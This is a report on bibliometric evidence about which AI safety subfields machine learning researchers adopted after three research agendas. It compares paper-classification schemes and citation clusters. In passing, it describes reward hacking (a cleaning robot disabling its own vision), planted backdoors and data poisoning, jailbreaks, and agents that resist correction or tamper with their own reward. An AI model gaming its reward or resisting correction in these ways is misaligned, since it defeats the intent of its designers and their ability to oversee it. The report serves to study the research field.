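# Publication evidence on which AI safety subfields machine learning researchers adopted

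## What the safety agendas asked for and what would count as adoption

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research looks for unintended behaviour in AI systems and tries to prevent or limit it. Most of the work concerns machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. Between 2016 and 2021, several groups published research agendas that listed open problems for machine learning researchers at large and often suggested experiments. Some of these problems already had long literatures, while others had almost none. Bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of papers, citations, authors and venues, can be used to check which problems the wider field then took up.

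### Three agendas

Most of the vocabulary comes from three agendas. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published the earliest, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in June 2016. It covers only accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

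The designer may give a cleaning robot the wrong objective. The robot may then knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect), or, if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, disable its own vision (reward hacking). The objective may also be right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the learning can go wrong. The robot may try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use behavior it learned in an office on a factory floor, where that behavior is dangerous (distributional shift).

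Some of these problems had already been studied more than others. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five, and they treated side effects and reward hacking more tentatively because less prior work existed. They mentioned anomaly detection only in a list of areas that might help with distributional shift, although they did want models that can detect when they are performing badly, which is a similar request. Near the end, the paper mentions privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics outside the five, but it does not mention machine ethics.

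DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, sorted safety problems into categories instead of listing them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments, each with two scores, the reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designer wants. The paper classes a problem as one of specification if the two differ, and as one of robustness if they match but the agent can still go wrong. A 2018 blog post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others at DeepMind added a third category, assurance, which covers understanding a system and keeping control of it. Later writers borrowed this three-part division.

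*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the categories with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its reward depends on the dirt it collects, it may puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification failure. If it breaks a vase, having never seen one in training, that is a robustness failure. Assurance covers whether people can interpret the vacuum's control policy and switch it off safely. In bibliometric work, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) sorted its search topics into these categories, and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, partly derived its own areas of robustness, interpretability and reward learning from them.

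The third agenda revised and widened the 2016 list after five years. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also signed the earlier paper, so the two are not independent opinions about what matters. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, named four areas:

- robustness, or withstanding adversaries and rare extreme events
- monitoring, which covers detecting misuse, checking a model's predictions and finding functions in it that nobody expected
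- alignment, or building models that represent and safely optimise human values that are hard to specify
- systemic safety, which applies machine learning to risks in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by the institutions in charge.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) picks out monitoring and systemic effects as the places where this agenda reaches further than its predecessor.

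Anomaly detection now comes first in the monitoring section, where it is meant to warn human operators of hazards and flag new kinds of misuse. The alignment section covers machine ethics, though mostly under other names. Hendrycks and colleagues propose models that learn what wellbeing and fairness consist of, and agents that behave morally while they pursue rewards. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a later forum post by Hendrycks and a colleague, uses the name "machine ethics" and describes the field as an alternative formulation of alignment.

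| Subfield | 2016 agenda | DeepMind's categories, as Juric and colleagues applied them | 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Related topic (security) | Robustness | Robustness |
| Distributional shift | One of the five problems | Robustness | Robustness |
| Anomaly detection | Possible help with distributional shift | No separate entry | Monitoring |
| Interpretability | Related topic (transparency) | Assurance | Part of monitoring (inspecting models) |
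| Alignment training | Partly under scalable oversight | Specification (value alignment) | Alignment |
| Machine ethics | Absent | No separate entry; AI ethics lies outside technical safety | Alignment |
| Fairness | Related topic | Specification | Related area |
| Privacy | Related topic | Assurance | Related area |

### What the subfields work on

- Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs that somebody designed to make it fail. A malware author, for instance, may keep altering a malicious program until the neural network that screens files lets it through.
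- Robustness to distributional shift is the ability to cope with inputs that differ from the training data without anyone having tampered with them. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and often reports high confidence in its wrong transcriptions.
- Anomaly detection means recognising inputs or behaviour unlike those seen in training (for inputs, researchers usually say out-of-distribution detection), so that a person or a fallback system can step in. An image classifier with a good detector would raise a flag at a picture of random noise instead of naming an object in it.
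- Interpretability research builds tools that turn a model's millions or billions of parameters into something people can follow. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of a photograph that most affected a classifier's answer.
- Alignment training teaches a model to follow human intentions or preferences. In the familiar version people rate a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they preferred.
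- Machine ethics tries to make AI systems represent and act on moral considerations, which is a different matter from the ethics of building and using AI. One proposal is an "artificial conscience" that blocks an agent's morally suspect actions before the agent carries them out.
- Fairness research looks for discrimination by machine learning systems and ways to remove it. A typical case is a loan-scoring model that marks down reliable applicants from one group.
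- Privacy research lets developers learn from sensitive data without exposing the people in it. A hospital might want a diagnostic model from which nobody can recover a patient's record.

Alignment training and machine ethics are the easiest pair to confuse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), also from DeepMind, assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions from data accurately enough that nobody has to write them down formally. Those intentions can be of any kind, including a taste in film summaries. Hendrycks and his colleague want machine ethics to leave such task preferences aside and model things ethicists have long argued over, such as wellbeing, impartiality and special obligations. A paper on human feedback therefore does not count as machine ethics merely because its introduction mentions human values.

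Sources also draw other category boundaries differently. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. For example, a face-recognition lock might work normally until someone wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then open. CSET puts data poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors, under robustness, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put backdoors under monitoring. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) sorts the literature into eight types of risk and lists interpretability work under "lack of monitoring" and human-feedback training under "lack of control enforcement". The word "specification" is also unreliable as a category label, since DeepMind (2019) gives robustness to small changes in the input as one example of a specification that a system should meet. Two counts of "robustness papers" can therefore differ a good deal because they define the category differently,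 even when the people counting agree on what each paper is about. There is also a dispute over which of these papers count as safety research.

### Where the papers appear

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at a few large annual conferences, above all the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Peer reviewers assess the full papers submitted, and the accepted ones form the main track. Some papers take other routes. The Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal, marks some articles in its *Accepted papers* as eligible for presentation at these conferences. ICML's *Downloads 2025* (2025) links to a separate call for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new results.

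Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with their own organisers and usually lighter review. ICLR's *Downloads 2026* (2026) lists one on monitoring models under drift and one on algorithmic fairness, alongside others on materials design and genomics. A workshop is evidence that organisers expected an audience for a topic, but weaker evidence that the field's ordinary reviewers accept the work, and early or unfinished papers are normal there. Some workshops publish in the official proceedings and many do not, so paper counts depend on which workshops are included. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) included those that do in its collection of papers from twelve conferences.

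A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before or without peer review. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because unreviewed work may not represent participation in a research community, many preprints later appear as conference papers and would be counted twice, and searching all of them was not feasible. However, this exclusion affects some research more than other research. Juric and colleagues observed that a considerable amount of interesting safety work never reaches a peer-reviewed outlet and appears at best as a preprint, and otherwise in blog posts and their comments. Some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had decided not to publish most of their work. The agendas themselves came out as preprints and a blog post.

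Main-track papers are still the best evidence of which topics general machine learning researchers adopted. A topic that is active on forums and missing from the proceedings may be healthy, but the wider field has not adopted it.

### Citations, counts and shares

A citation alone doesn't show adoption, because researchers may cite a paper to build on it, to disagree with it or to supply a reference for an opening paragraph. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the 2016 agenda in a background section to explain what AI safety is, then turn to a problem of their own, the control of open-ended search. That citation shouldn't count as adoption of one of the agenda's five problems. Conversely, a paper on out-of-distribution detection can advance an item on the 2021 agenda without citing any safety document. Roytburg and Miller describe citations as noisy and imperfect signals of intellectual reception,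 and preferred to study co-authorship. Citations are more informative in bulk, where heavy mutual citation can reveal a group of papers that belong together.

Counting papers avoids some of this, but conference growth inflates the counts. Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026) reports that ICML accepted more than 6,500 papers that year. At that size, almost any topic can have more papers than it had a decade earlier, even if its share of the conference has fallen. For example, if a conference grows from 1,000 accepted papers to 6,500 and a topic grows from 20 papers to 65, the topic's count more than triples while its share halves from 2% to 1%. For this reason, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post that classifies every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, gives safety's share of accepted papers as well as the raw number.

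Shares can mislead too, because they must add up to one. If a conference accepts many more papers on language models, an older topic's share falls even when its researchers publish as much as before. Small topics also vary more by chance, relative to their size. Chance variation in a count is roughly its square root, so a topic with nine papers this year could have six or twelve the next with no change in researchers' interest. A share is informative only alongside the count and over several years.

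### Four signs of adoption

In this report, adoption means that researchers outside dedicated safety organisations publish sustained work on a subfield at general machine learning venues. The report tests for adoption using four signs, which are its own criteria and not an established standard.

A rising share of accepted papers comes first because it most directly measures attention relative to everything else researchers could have worked on. It can mislead if authors relabel old work once a term becomes fashionable. Hendrycks and colleagues mention academics who over-optimise bibliometric proxies at the expense of research impact as an example of how measures become less reliable when people optimise for them.

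A safety subfield counts as adopted if researchers outside safety organisations publish on it. A topic's share of papers can also rise because a few safety institutes have learned to write conference papers, without the rest of the field taking up the topic. Some affiliations are hard to classify, such as a safety team inside a large AI company, but a subfield with authors at dozens of ordinary university departments is a clear enough case of adoption.

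Lasting venues or benchmarks show that a topic no longer depends on its founders. A benchmark is a shared test with comparable scores, so people can contribute even if they have no interest in the topic's original motivation. RobustBench, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, is one such benchmark for adversarial robustness. Specialised conferences are more ambiguous evidence of adoption. The Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, for example, gives its subject a lasting venue, but it could also draw papers away from general conferences and so lower the subject's share there.

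The remaining sign of adoption is work that continues after the first wave of papers. A striking result in any part of machine learning can produce a burst of follow-up papers, so two productive years are weak evidence of adoption. By 2026 there are ten years of papers since the first agenda and five since the last, which is long enough to distinguish a burst from sustained work on the older topics and only just long enough on the newer ones.

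No formula combines the four. A subfield that shows all of them counts as adopted, while one with a rising share but few outside authors does not, or not yet. An established subfield whose share holds steady while outsiders keep publishing on it is harder to judge, and the answer depends heavily on the state of the literature before the agendas. Even when a subfield counts as adopted, an agenda did not necessarily cause the work. The 2021 reference list includes a 2013 study of attacks on trained classifiers and a baseline method for out-of-distribution detection that Hendrycks himself published with Kevin Gimpel at ICLR 2017, so the agenda's requests on both topics were for more of something that already existed.

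## Deciding which papers count as AI safety

Measuring safety's place in machine learning requires deciding which papers count as safety research, and there is no agreed rule for this. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a field that policymakers listen to and grantmakers fund, but whose members have not agreed on what makes a topic part of it. The choice of rule greatly affects the counts. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety research, Silva and Oduro labeled only 27.3% as safety.

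### Four definitions

The broadest of the four definitions comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on AI research. ETO counts research on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Its rationale is that a deployed system may encounter data, demands or malicious inputs that it never encountered in training. The definition therefore covers adversarial inputs, distribution shift, explainability, reward specification, alignment, undesired bias, monitoring, testing, and AI systems that coordinate well with people.

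ETO also lists what it leaves out:

- most privacy-preserving machine learning
- research agendas and bibliometric studies
- arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean
- AI tools against problems that exist independently of AI, such as cyber intrusion.

The last exclusion removes much of what the 2021 agenda called systemic safety, so even a broad definition doesn't cover everything in the agendas. Only some machine ethics work counts as AI safety. A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values probably counts, but a paper arguing that utilitarianism is better than other moral theories probably doesn't.

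ETO uses a classifier to identify AI safety articles. CSET staff first labelled a sample by hand, and ETO wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, to predict those labels. It kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they applied, trained the classifier on their combined output, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its corpus. ETO asks readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates.

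Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the main topic of every paper that matched at least one keyword as safety, ethics or neither, based on its title and abstract. Their prompt described safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and true to their intended behaviour, and listed interpretability as part of that work. It put privacy, fairness and transparency under ethics. Of 102,329 papers, 11,831 matched a keyword and 6,442 remained after the model's classification. Roytburg and Miller then used the keywords again to sort the remaining papers, labelling those that matched only safety terms "pure" safety and those that matched terms from both lists "mixed".

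The checks on this procedure are decent but not as strong as they look. The keywords caught 91% of 75 known safety papers, but Roytburg and Miller had sampled those papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so the true rate is probably lower. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions agreed with each other on 111. The paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance,

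$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. But 0.925 is simply 111 divided by 120, which is $p_o$. If both people had said yes half the time, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still good. A stranger result is that the model rejected 11 of the 613 papers that reached it from ICLR and 932 of the 1,970 from NeurIPS, although the two conferences publish much the same kind of work.

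Silva and Oduro use a frontier definition of safety, which covers any research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophic risk. They assign each paper to exactly one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability (which includes explanation methods) or general machine learning. A language model from the DeepSeek family sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with instructions to keep a paper in safety or ethics when in doubt. A second pass then removed papers that addressed safety or ethics only in passing, and it confirmed 2,182 of the 3,172 papers first classed as safety.

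The scheme relies heavily on a few rules for borderline cases. Attacks on narrow vision models, and defences against them, count as reliability research, but the same work on large language models or agents counts as safety. Work on explaining decisions to the people they affect counts as ethics. Interpretability that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety, even if the model is a toy. Privacy-preserving learning counts as ethics, but an attack that extracts training data from a large language model counts as safety.

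The AI Safety Research Tracker, the dataset behind the 2026 post on papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, also used a DeepSeek model and four classes. The classes are safety ("frontier and misalignment"); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Its makers concede that the border between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and they publish the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can dispute it. Its class names and many of its subdomain names are close to Silva and Oduro's, so agreement between the two counts is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated schemes would be.

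### Five papers under each definition

The differences are easier to see with particular papers. Suppose a conference accepts these five:

- an attack that changes a few pixels so that an image classifier takes a stop sign for a speed limit
- a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something its developer trained it to refuse
- a method that tells a rejected loan applicant which change in income would have altered the decision
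- a circuit analysis, which traces how the parts of a tiny network trained only to add numbers carry out the addition
- a faster way to train models with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person's record.

The table applies the published rules to each. The entries are readings of those rules, not labels that any of the four projects assigned.

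| Paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | AI Safety Research Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a vision model | Safety | Safety, if the abstract contains a keyword | Unclear, probably reliability in most cases | Reliability |
| Jailbreak of a chatbot | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Explanation for a loan applicant | Safety | Safety, ethics or mixed, depending on the wording | Reliability or ethics | Ethics |
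| Circuit analysis of a toy model | Probably safety | Safety | Probably safety | Safety |
| Differential privacy | Not safety | Ethics, if the abstract contains a keyword | Not safety | Ethics |

So four of the five papers probably count as AI safety under ETO's definition, and two count under Silva and Oduro's. If a conference consisted of papers like these five in equal numbers, safety research would make up 80% of it under the first definition and 40% under the second, even if every abstract were read correctly.

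Some entries are less certain than others. ETO lists explainability without qualification, but it also requires a direct link to deployed systems, which a network that only adds numbers doesn't have. Roytburg and Miller's printed keyword lists contain neither "adversarial example" nor "differential privacy", so a paper on either would reach the language model only if it matched another term, such as "testing" or "data privacy". (The printed lists have roughly 80 terms each, fewer than the reported 114 and 102, so both terms may have been used.) The Tracker's entry for the vision attack is a guess based on its results. Adversarial robustness was its largest safety topic in 2020–2022, before chatbots were a common target, so the Tracker must have counted some attacks on other kinds of model. But it found only 105 safety papers in those three years, far too few to include all the work on fooling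 image classifiers.

Silva and Oduro define AI safety in terms of highly capable systems, yet their rules include the circuit analysis of a network that can only add and exclude the attack on a vision classifier that may be steering a car. One reason to include the circuit analysis is that people who study toy models usually hope their methods will carry over to large ones. Still, the decision here depends on the rule for borderline cases rather than the headline definition, and that rule affects many papers, since interpretability accounts for 761 of their 2,182 confirmed safety papers. The privacy rules are similarly odd, because a paper that extracts personal data from a language model counts as safety, while a paper on training models not to leak such data counts as ethics.

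### The same papers under two schemes

Silva and Oduro tested how much this matters by matching titles between their collection and Roytburg and Miller's. They found 4,317 papers in both, which is 79.3% of Roytburg and Miller's papers from the venues that both projects cover.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
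| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

The four columns on the right give Silva and Oduro's classes. The two schemes mostly match on what counts as ethics research but differ on nearly three-quarters of the safety papers. Model error can't explain a gap this large. When Silva and Oduro ran a second language model from a different family on a sample, it chose the same class as the first, out of four, for an estimated 95% of papers. This shows only that two models can apply the same written definition consistently, not that the definition is good.

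The 31.0% in reliability is expected from the definitions, because Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety and Silva and Oduro don't. The 32.1% in general machine learning is a bigger problem for the broad count. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. There, "conservative" usually means that a learning agent stays close to the data it has, often just to get a higher score. If they are right, about 600 of the 1,882 papers are about something other than safety. A defender of the broad count could reply that the 2016 agenda proposed research on agents that avoid untested actions, under the heading of safe exploration. Some of the 600 papers probably do belong under that heading.

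The comparison uses the labels from Silva and Oduro's first pass, which deliberately kept doubtful papers. Their second pass could only remove papers from the safety class, so the confirmed overlap can't be higher than 27.3% and is probably lower. Agreement was above 95% at the two specialised ethics conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), but 37.3% at NeurIPS. The definition therefore matters most at general conferences such as NeurIPS, which are where adoption would have to show up.

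None of this is visible in the totals. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2.8% of their collection, and Silva and Oduro confirmed 2,182, or 3.1% of theirs. The percentages are similar, but only about 680 of the matched papers, whatever Roytburg and Miller had called them, are among the 3,172 in Silva and Oduro's first-pass safety class. The gap is partly due to dates, since Roytburg and Miller had no papers from NeurIPS or ICML 2025, and partly to titles that failed to match. The keyword step probably explains much of the rest. Even with a broad definition, a keyword filter can miss papers that a model applying a narrow definition to every abstract would catch.

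### The case for breadth

*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is the fullest defence of a broad definition. They object to treating AI safety as mainly a project to prevent human extinction. They argue that this excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt the extinction arguments a reason to resist safety measures in general. In a Tech Policy Press article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus sidelines engineers who are already repairing brittle systems.

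They supported the argument with a systematic review. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". The search returned 2,666 papers, and they added another 117 by following references out from 11 influential papers. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation showed no clear need for safe AI, and papers too tied to one application, which left 383.

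The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as work on classifiers that keep working when some of the training labels are wrong. The second largest was lack of monitoring, which includes interpretability. The smallest of the eight groups was undesirable behaviour, where the reviewers put papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward, along with papers that discuss existential risk directly. The reviewers conclude that AI safety grew out of ordinary safety engineering, as practised in aviation or medicine, and should be defined broadly enough to include all of this work.

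The review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed work with a stated safety motive has little to do with extinction. It is much weaker evidence about the proportions of different kinds of safety work. A search for "robust" will find papers on noise and outliers, because statisticians have long used the word to mean resistance to both. One of the review's clusters of terms includes support vector machines and random forests, which are standard classification methods not specific to AI safety. Requiring a safety motive should have removed the worst cases, though this depends on how the reviewers read each paper. The indexes also leave out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the work on advanced AI appears, so that group is small partly because of where the reviewers looked. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this omission and tried to reduce it by following references to influential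 preprints.

There is also a historical argument for a broad definition, and it is the better one for judging the agendas. Both the 2016 and the 2021 agenda included robustness. Silva and Oduro recognise that older technical agendas count robustness as safety, and they describe their own definition as the dominant institutional one when they wrote. Applying their definition to papers from 2020 would judge those papers by a standard that became dominant later.

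### The case for a narrow class

The main worry about a broad definition of AI safety is that it counts ordinary progress as safety progress. For example, a larger image classifier may make fewer mistakes on blurred photographs simply because it makes fewer mistakes on all photographs. A loose definition would count this as a robustness result, so a field that only built better classifiers would seem to be investing heavily in safety. Silva and Oduro give this as their reason for keeping reliability in a separate class, and cite the "safetywashing" study by Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) in support. ETO partly guards against the same problem by excluding work on accuracy or efficiency in general and treating papers whose claimed value rests on benchmark gains as less likely to qualify.

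A second, practical reason to use the frontier definition is that it matches the published safety frameworks of the large AI developers, which describe what a company will do if a model becomes able, for instance, to help with biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Policymakers can use a count based on this definition to see how much peer-reviewed research bears on the risks those companies have promised to act on, which they couldn't do with a count that included work on random forests with noisy labels.

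Silva and Oduro adopted the narrow definition in order to criticise it. They argue that it leaves out racial harm, above all harm to Black people. They also recognised that their rules classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so a finding that safety papers rarely deal with race would be partly true by construction. They therefore added measures that don't depend on how a paper is classified, such as whether its abstract describes a racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. Any claim that the field neglects a topic needs a similar check if the definition has already assigned that topic to another field.

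### Definitions that settle adoption in advance

Some ways of deciding which papers count as AI safety are reasonable for other purposes but unsuitable for measuring adoption. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) wanted a larger set of safety papers to compare with ethics papers. Since no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, they added 1,397 papers from a list of 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers to the 383 from their review. This is a sensible shortcut for comparing the subject matter of the two fields, but the collection can't show whether outsiders took up a topic, because most of its papers were found through a list of insiders.

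Motive is also a poor criterion. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* catalogues research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its compilers called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and leaned towards leaving them out, on the grounds that such work would exist even if concerns about the safety of transformative AI motivated nobody's research. That test suits a donor who wants to know what safety funding has bought. But it would make adoption look like decline, because a topic drops out of the count once ordinary researchers pursue it for their own reasons.

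The frontier definition similarly leaves out work on older agenda items. A vision researcher who read the 2021 agenda and spent the next five years on classifiers that withstand attack would add nothing to Silva and Oduro's safety count. They suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition add the reliability class to the safety class. This helps, but it would bring back only 58.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, and most of the others would still be classed as general machine learning. For a single agenda item, it is safer to count the papers on that item directly, whichever class they fall in, because whether a topic such as adversarial robustness spread through the field does not depend on whether it is called safety research.

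## Grouping papers by citation

An analyst can use citations to find the papers on an agenda item without first deciding whether the item belongs to AI safety. An algorithm groups papers that cite one another heavily, and the analyst then checks what each group is about. CSET's Map of Science sorts most of the world's research literature into such groups, called citation clusters. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched it for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, which includes much of alignment training, a model learns what its objective should be, usually from people, instead of starting with a fixed one.

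### How the clusters form

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues describe the method behind the clusters in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021). They merged four databases of publications, one of them Chinese, and removed duplicates. They kept the roughly 55 million papers that had at least one reference and at least one citation, and linked each paper to the ones it cites.

The Leiden algorithm, a standard tool for finding groups in networks, then looked for the division with the highest modularity. Modularity measures how many more links fall inside the groups than chance would put there. In its textbook form, for a network with $m$ links,

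$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where $L_c$ is the number of links inside cluster $c$ and $d_c$ is the number of link ends attached to its papers. Suppose citations connect each pair among three papers on adversarial examples and each pair among three papers on interpretability, and one more citation joins the two sets. There are 7 links, and each set has 3 internal links and 7 link ends, so two clusters give $Q = 2(3/7 - 1/4) \approx 0.36$. A single cluster of all six papers gives 0. Moving one of the two joining papers into the wrong set gives 0.12. The algorithm would therefore separate the two topics with no information about what the papers say.

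The number of clusters on a topic means little, because the analysts choose how large the clusters should be. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 values of a setting called the resolution and kept the one that brought the average cluster closest to several hundred papers. They then dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moved its papers to the clusters they shared the most links with. This produced 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million papers. A different resolution could have split the papers on adversarial examples into five clusters or merged them with papers on another topic.

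Tests of the method are only partly reassuring. Rahkovsky and colleagues repeated the clustering from ten random starting points, and the overall modularity barely changed, but that doesn't show that the same papers ended up together each time. They also looked at review articles, which usually cover one coherent topic, and found that on average only about 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Most topics seem to spread over several clusters, and a single cluster shows the dense core of a literature better than its full extent.

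### From 42 clusters to eight

Toner and Acharya began with three overviews of safety research, including DeepMind's 2018 blog post, and picked out terms typical of each area. Their robustness terms included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "graceful degradation". For interpretability they used "transparency" and any word beginning "interpretab" or "explainab". The reward-learning terms ranged from "imitation learning" and "human feedback" to "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal.

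A cluster became a candidate if at least 5% of its papers contained one of the terms and at least 50% were about AI. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* explains that CSET measured the AI share by training a language model on preprints already filed under AI and machine learning categories, then using it to label other papers. The 5% threshold is deliberately low because many relevant papers use other words, and their citations can still place them in the right cluster. Nearly every paper in a cluster may therefore be relevant even if only 5% contain a given term.

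Forty-two clusters qualified. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 recent titles from each and dropped 29 clusters, including ones on electronic health records, visual navigation and spelling correction (probably included because of the keyword "error correction"). For the remaining 13, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers and estimated the proportion that was relevant. They dropped every cluster below 40%, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

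The 40% cut-off made little difference. All five discarded clusters were candidates for interpretability, and the highest score among them was 28%, while every cluster that was kept scored at least 56%. Any cut-off between those scores would have kept the same eight clusters. Multiplying the size of each discarded cluster by its estimated relevance gives a loss of only about 530 interpretability papers. The keyword step is riskier, because nobody read any papers from the clusters that failed it. Toner and Acharya present the analysis as a first exploration and report no test of whether a second reader would have agreed with their judgements.

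### What the eight clusters contain

| Area | Main contents | Papers | Estimated relevance | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors, with some uses of AI in cybersecurity | 967 | 82% | 790 |
| Robustness | Testing and verification of machine learning systems | 781 | 79% | 620 |
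| Interpretability | Methods for understanding models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% | 3,030 |
| Interpretability | Extraction of decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,170 |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them, mostly by copying demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% | 1,530 |
| Reward learning | Inferring rewards from behaviour, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% | 1,100 or 760 |
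| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% | 270 or 260 |

The last column multiplies size by estimated relevance and rounds to the nearest ten. The three robustness clusters contain 6,154 papers, and 4,406 of them, about 72%, are in the cluster on adversarial examples. Weighted by relevance, the robustness total is

$$4{,}406 \times 0.96 + 967 \times 0.82 + 781 \times 0.79 \approx 5{,}640.$$

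The same calculation gives about 4,200 papers for interpretability and 2,900 for reward learning.

The reward-learning total is the least reliable. Toner and Acharya give two of its clusters a relevance of 81% and 62% in their main text but 56% and 59% in an appendix, without explaining the difference. With the appendix figures, the total falls to about 2,550. The three-point gap is trivial, but the 25-point gap is too large to be chance, since each estimate has a 95% margin of about 10 points and two independent samples would rarely differ by more than 14. A copying error or a leftover draft figure seems more likely than a stricter rule in the appendix for robots that copy demonstrations, a category that Toner and Acharya had doubts about including. A stricter rule should have lowered the estimate for the largest reward-learning cluster the most, because most of its papers are about demonstrations,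 but that estimate is 68% in both places. The cluster with the 25-point gap is above the 40% threshold with either figure.

Whichever figures are right, reward learning fits the agendas less well than the other two areas. Toner and Acharya found that much of the work came from robotics and aimed at things like making a robot more responsive to its user. Few of these papers seemed to be motivated by concern about badly specified goals. The count of 2,900 papers therefore mostly measures research on human-robot interaction, and is weak evidence that researchers had taken up alignment training by 2021.

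Toner and Acharya compared the eight clusters with all clusters in which more than half the papers were about AI. These nearly 2,000 clusters contained over 1.9 million papers. The eight safety clusters held about 0.8% of those papers, or just under 0.7% after weighting by relevance. This share is probably too low even for these three areas, because it leaves out relevant papers in other clusters. For instance, a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning may be in a general reinforcement learning cluster. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a much broader definition of safety, estimates the share at about 2%.

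The growth figures also need some care, because Toner and Acharya plot the number of papers per year, not each topic's share of AI research. Robustness must have gained share, since its clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015, then took off around 2017 and reached thousands of papers within a few years. Reward learning already had a steady output in the early 2010s and grew less sharply afterwards. AI research as a whole was also growing quickly, so reward learning's share may have risen, stayed flat or fallen.

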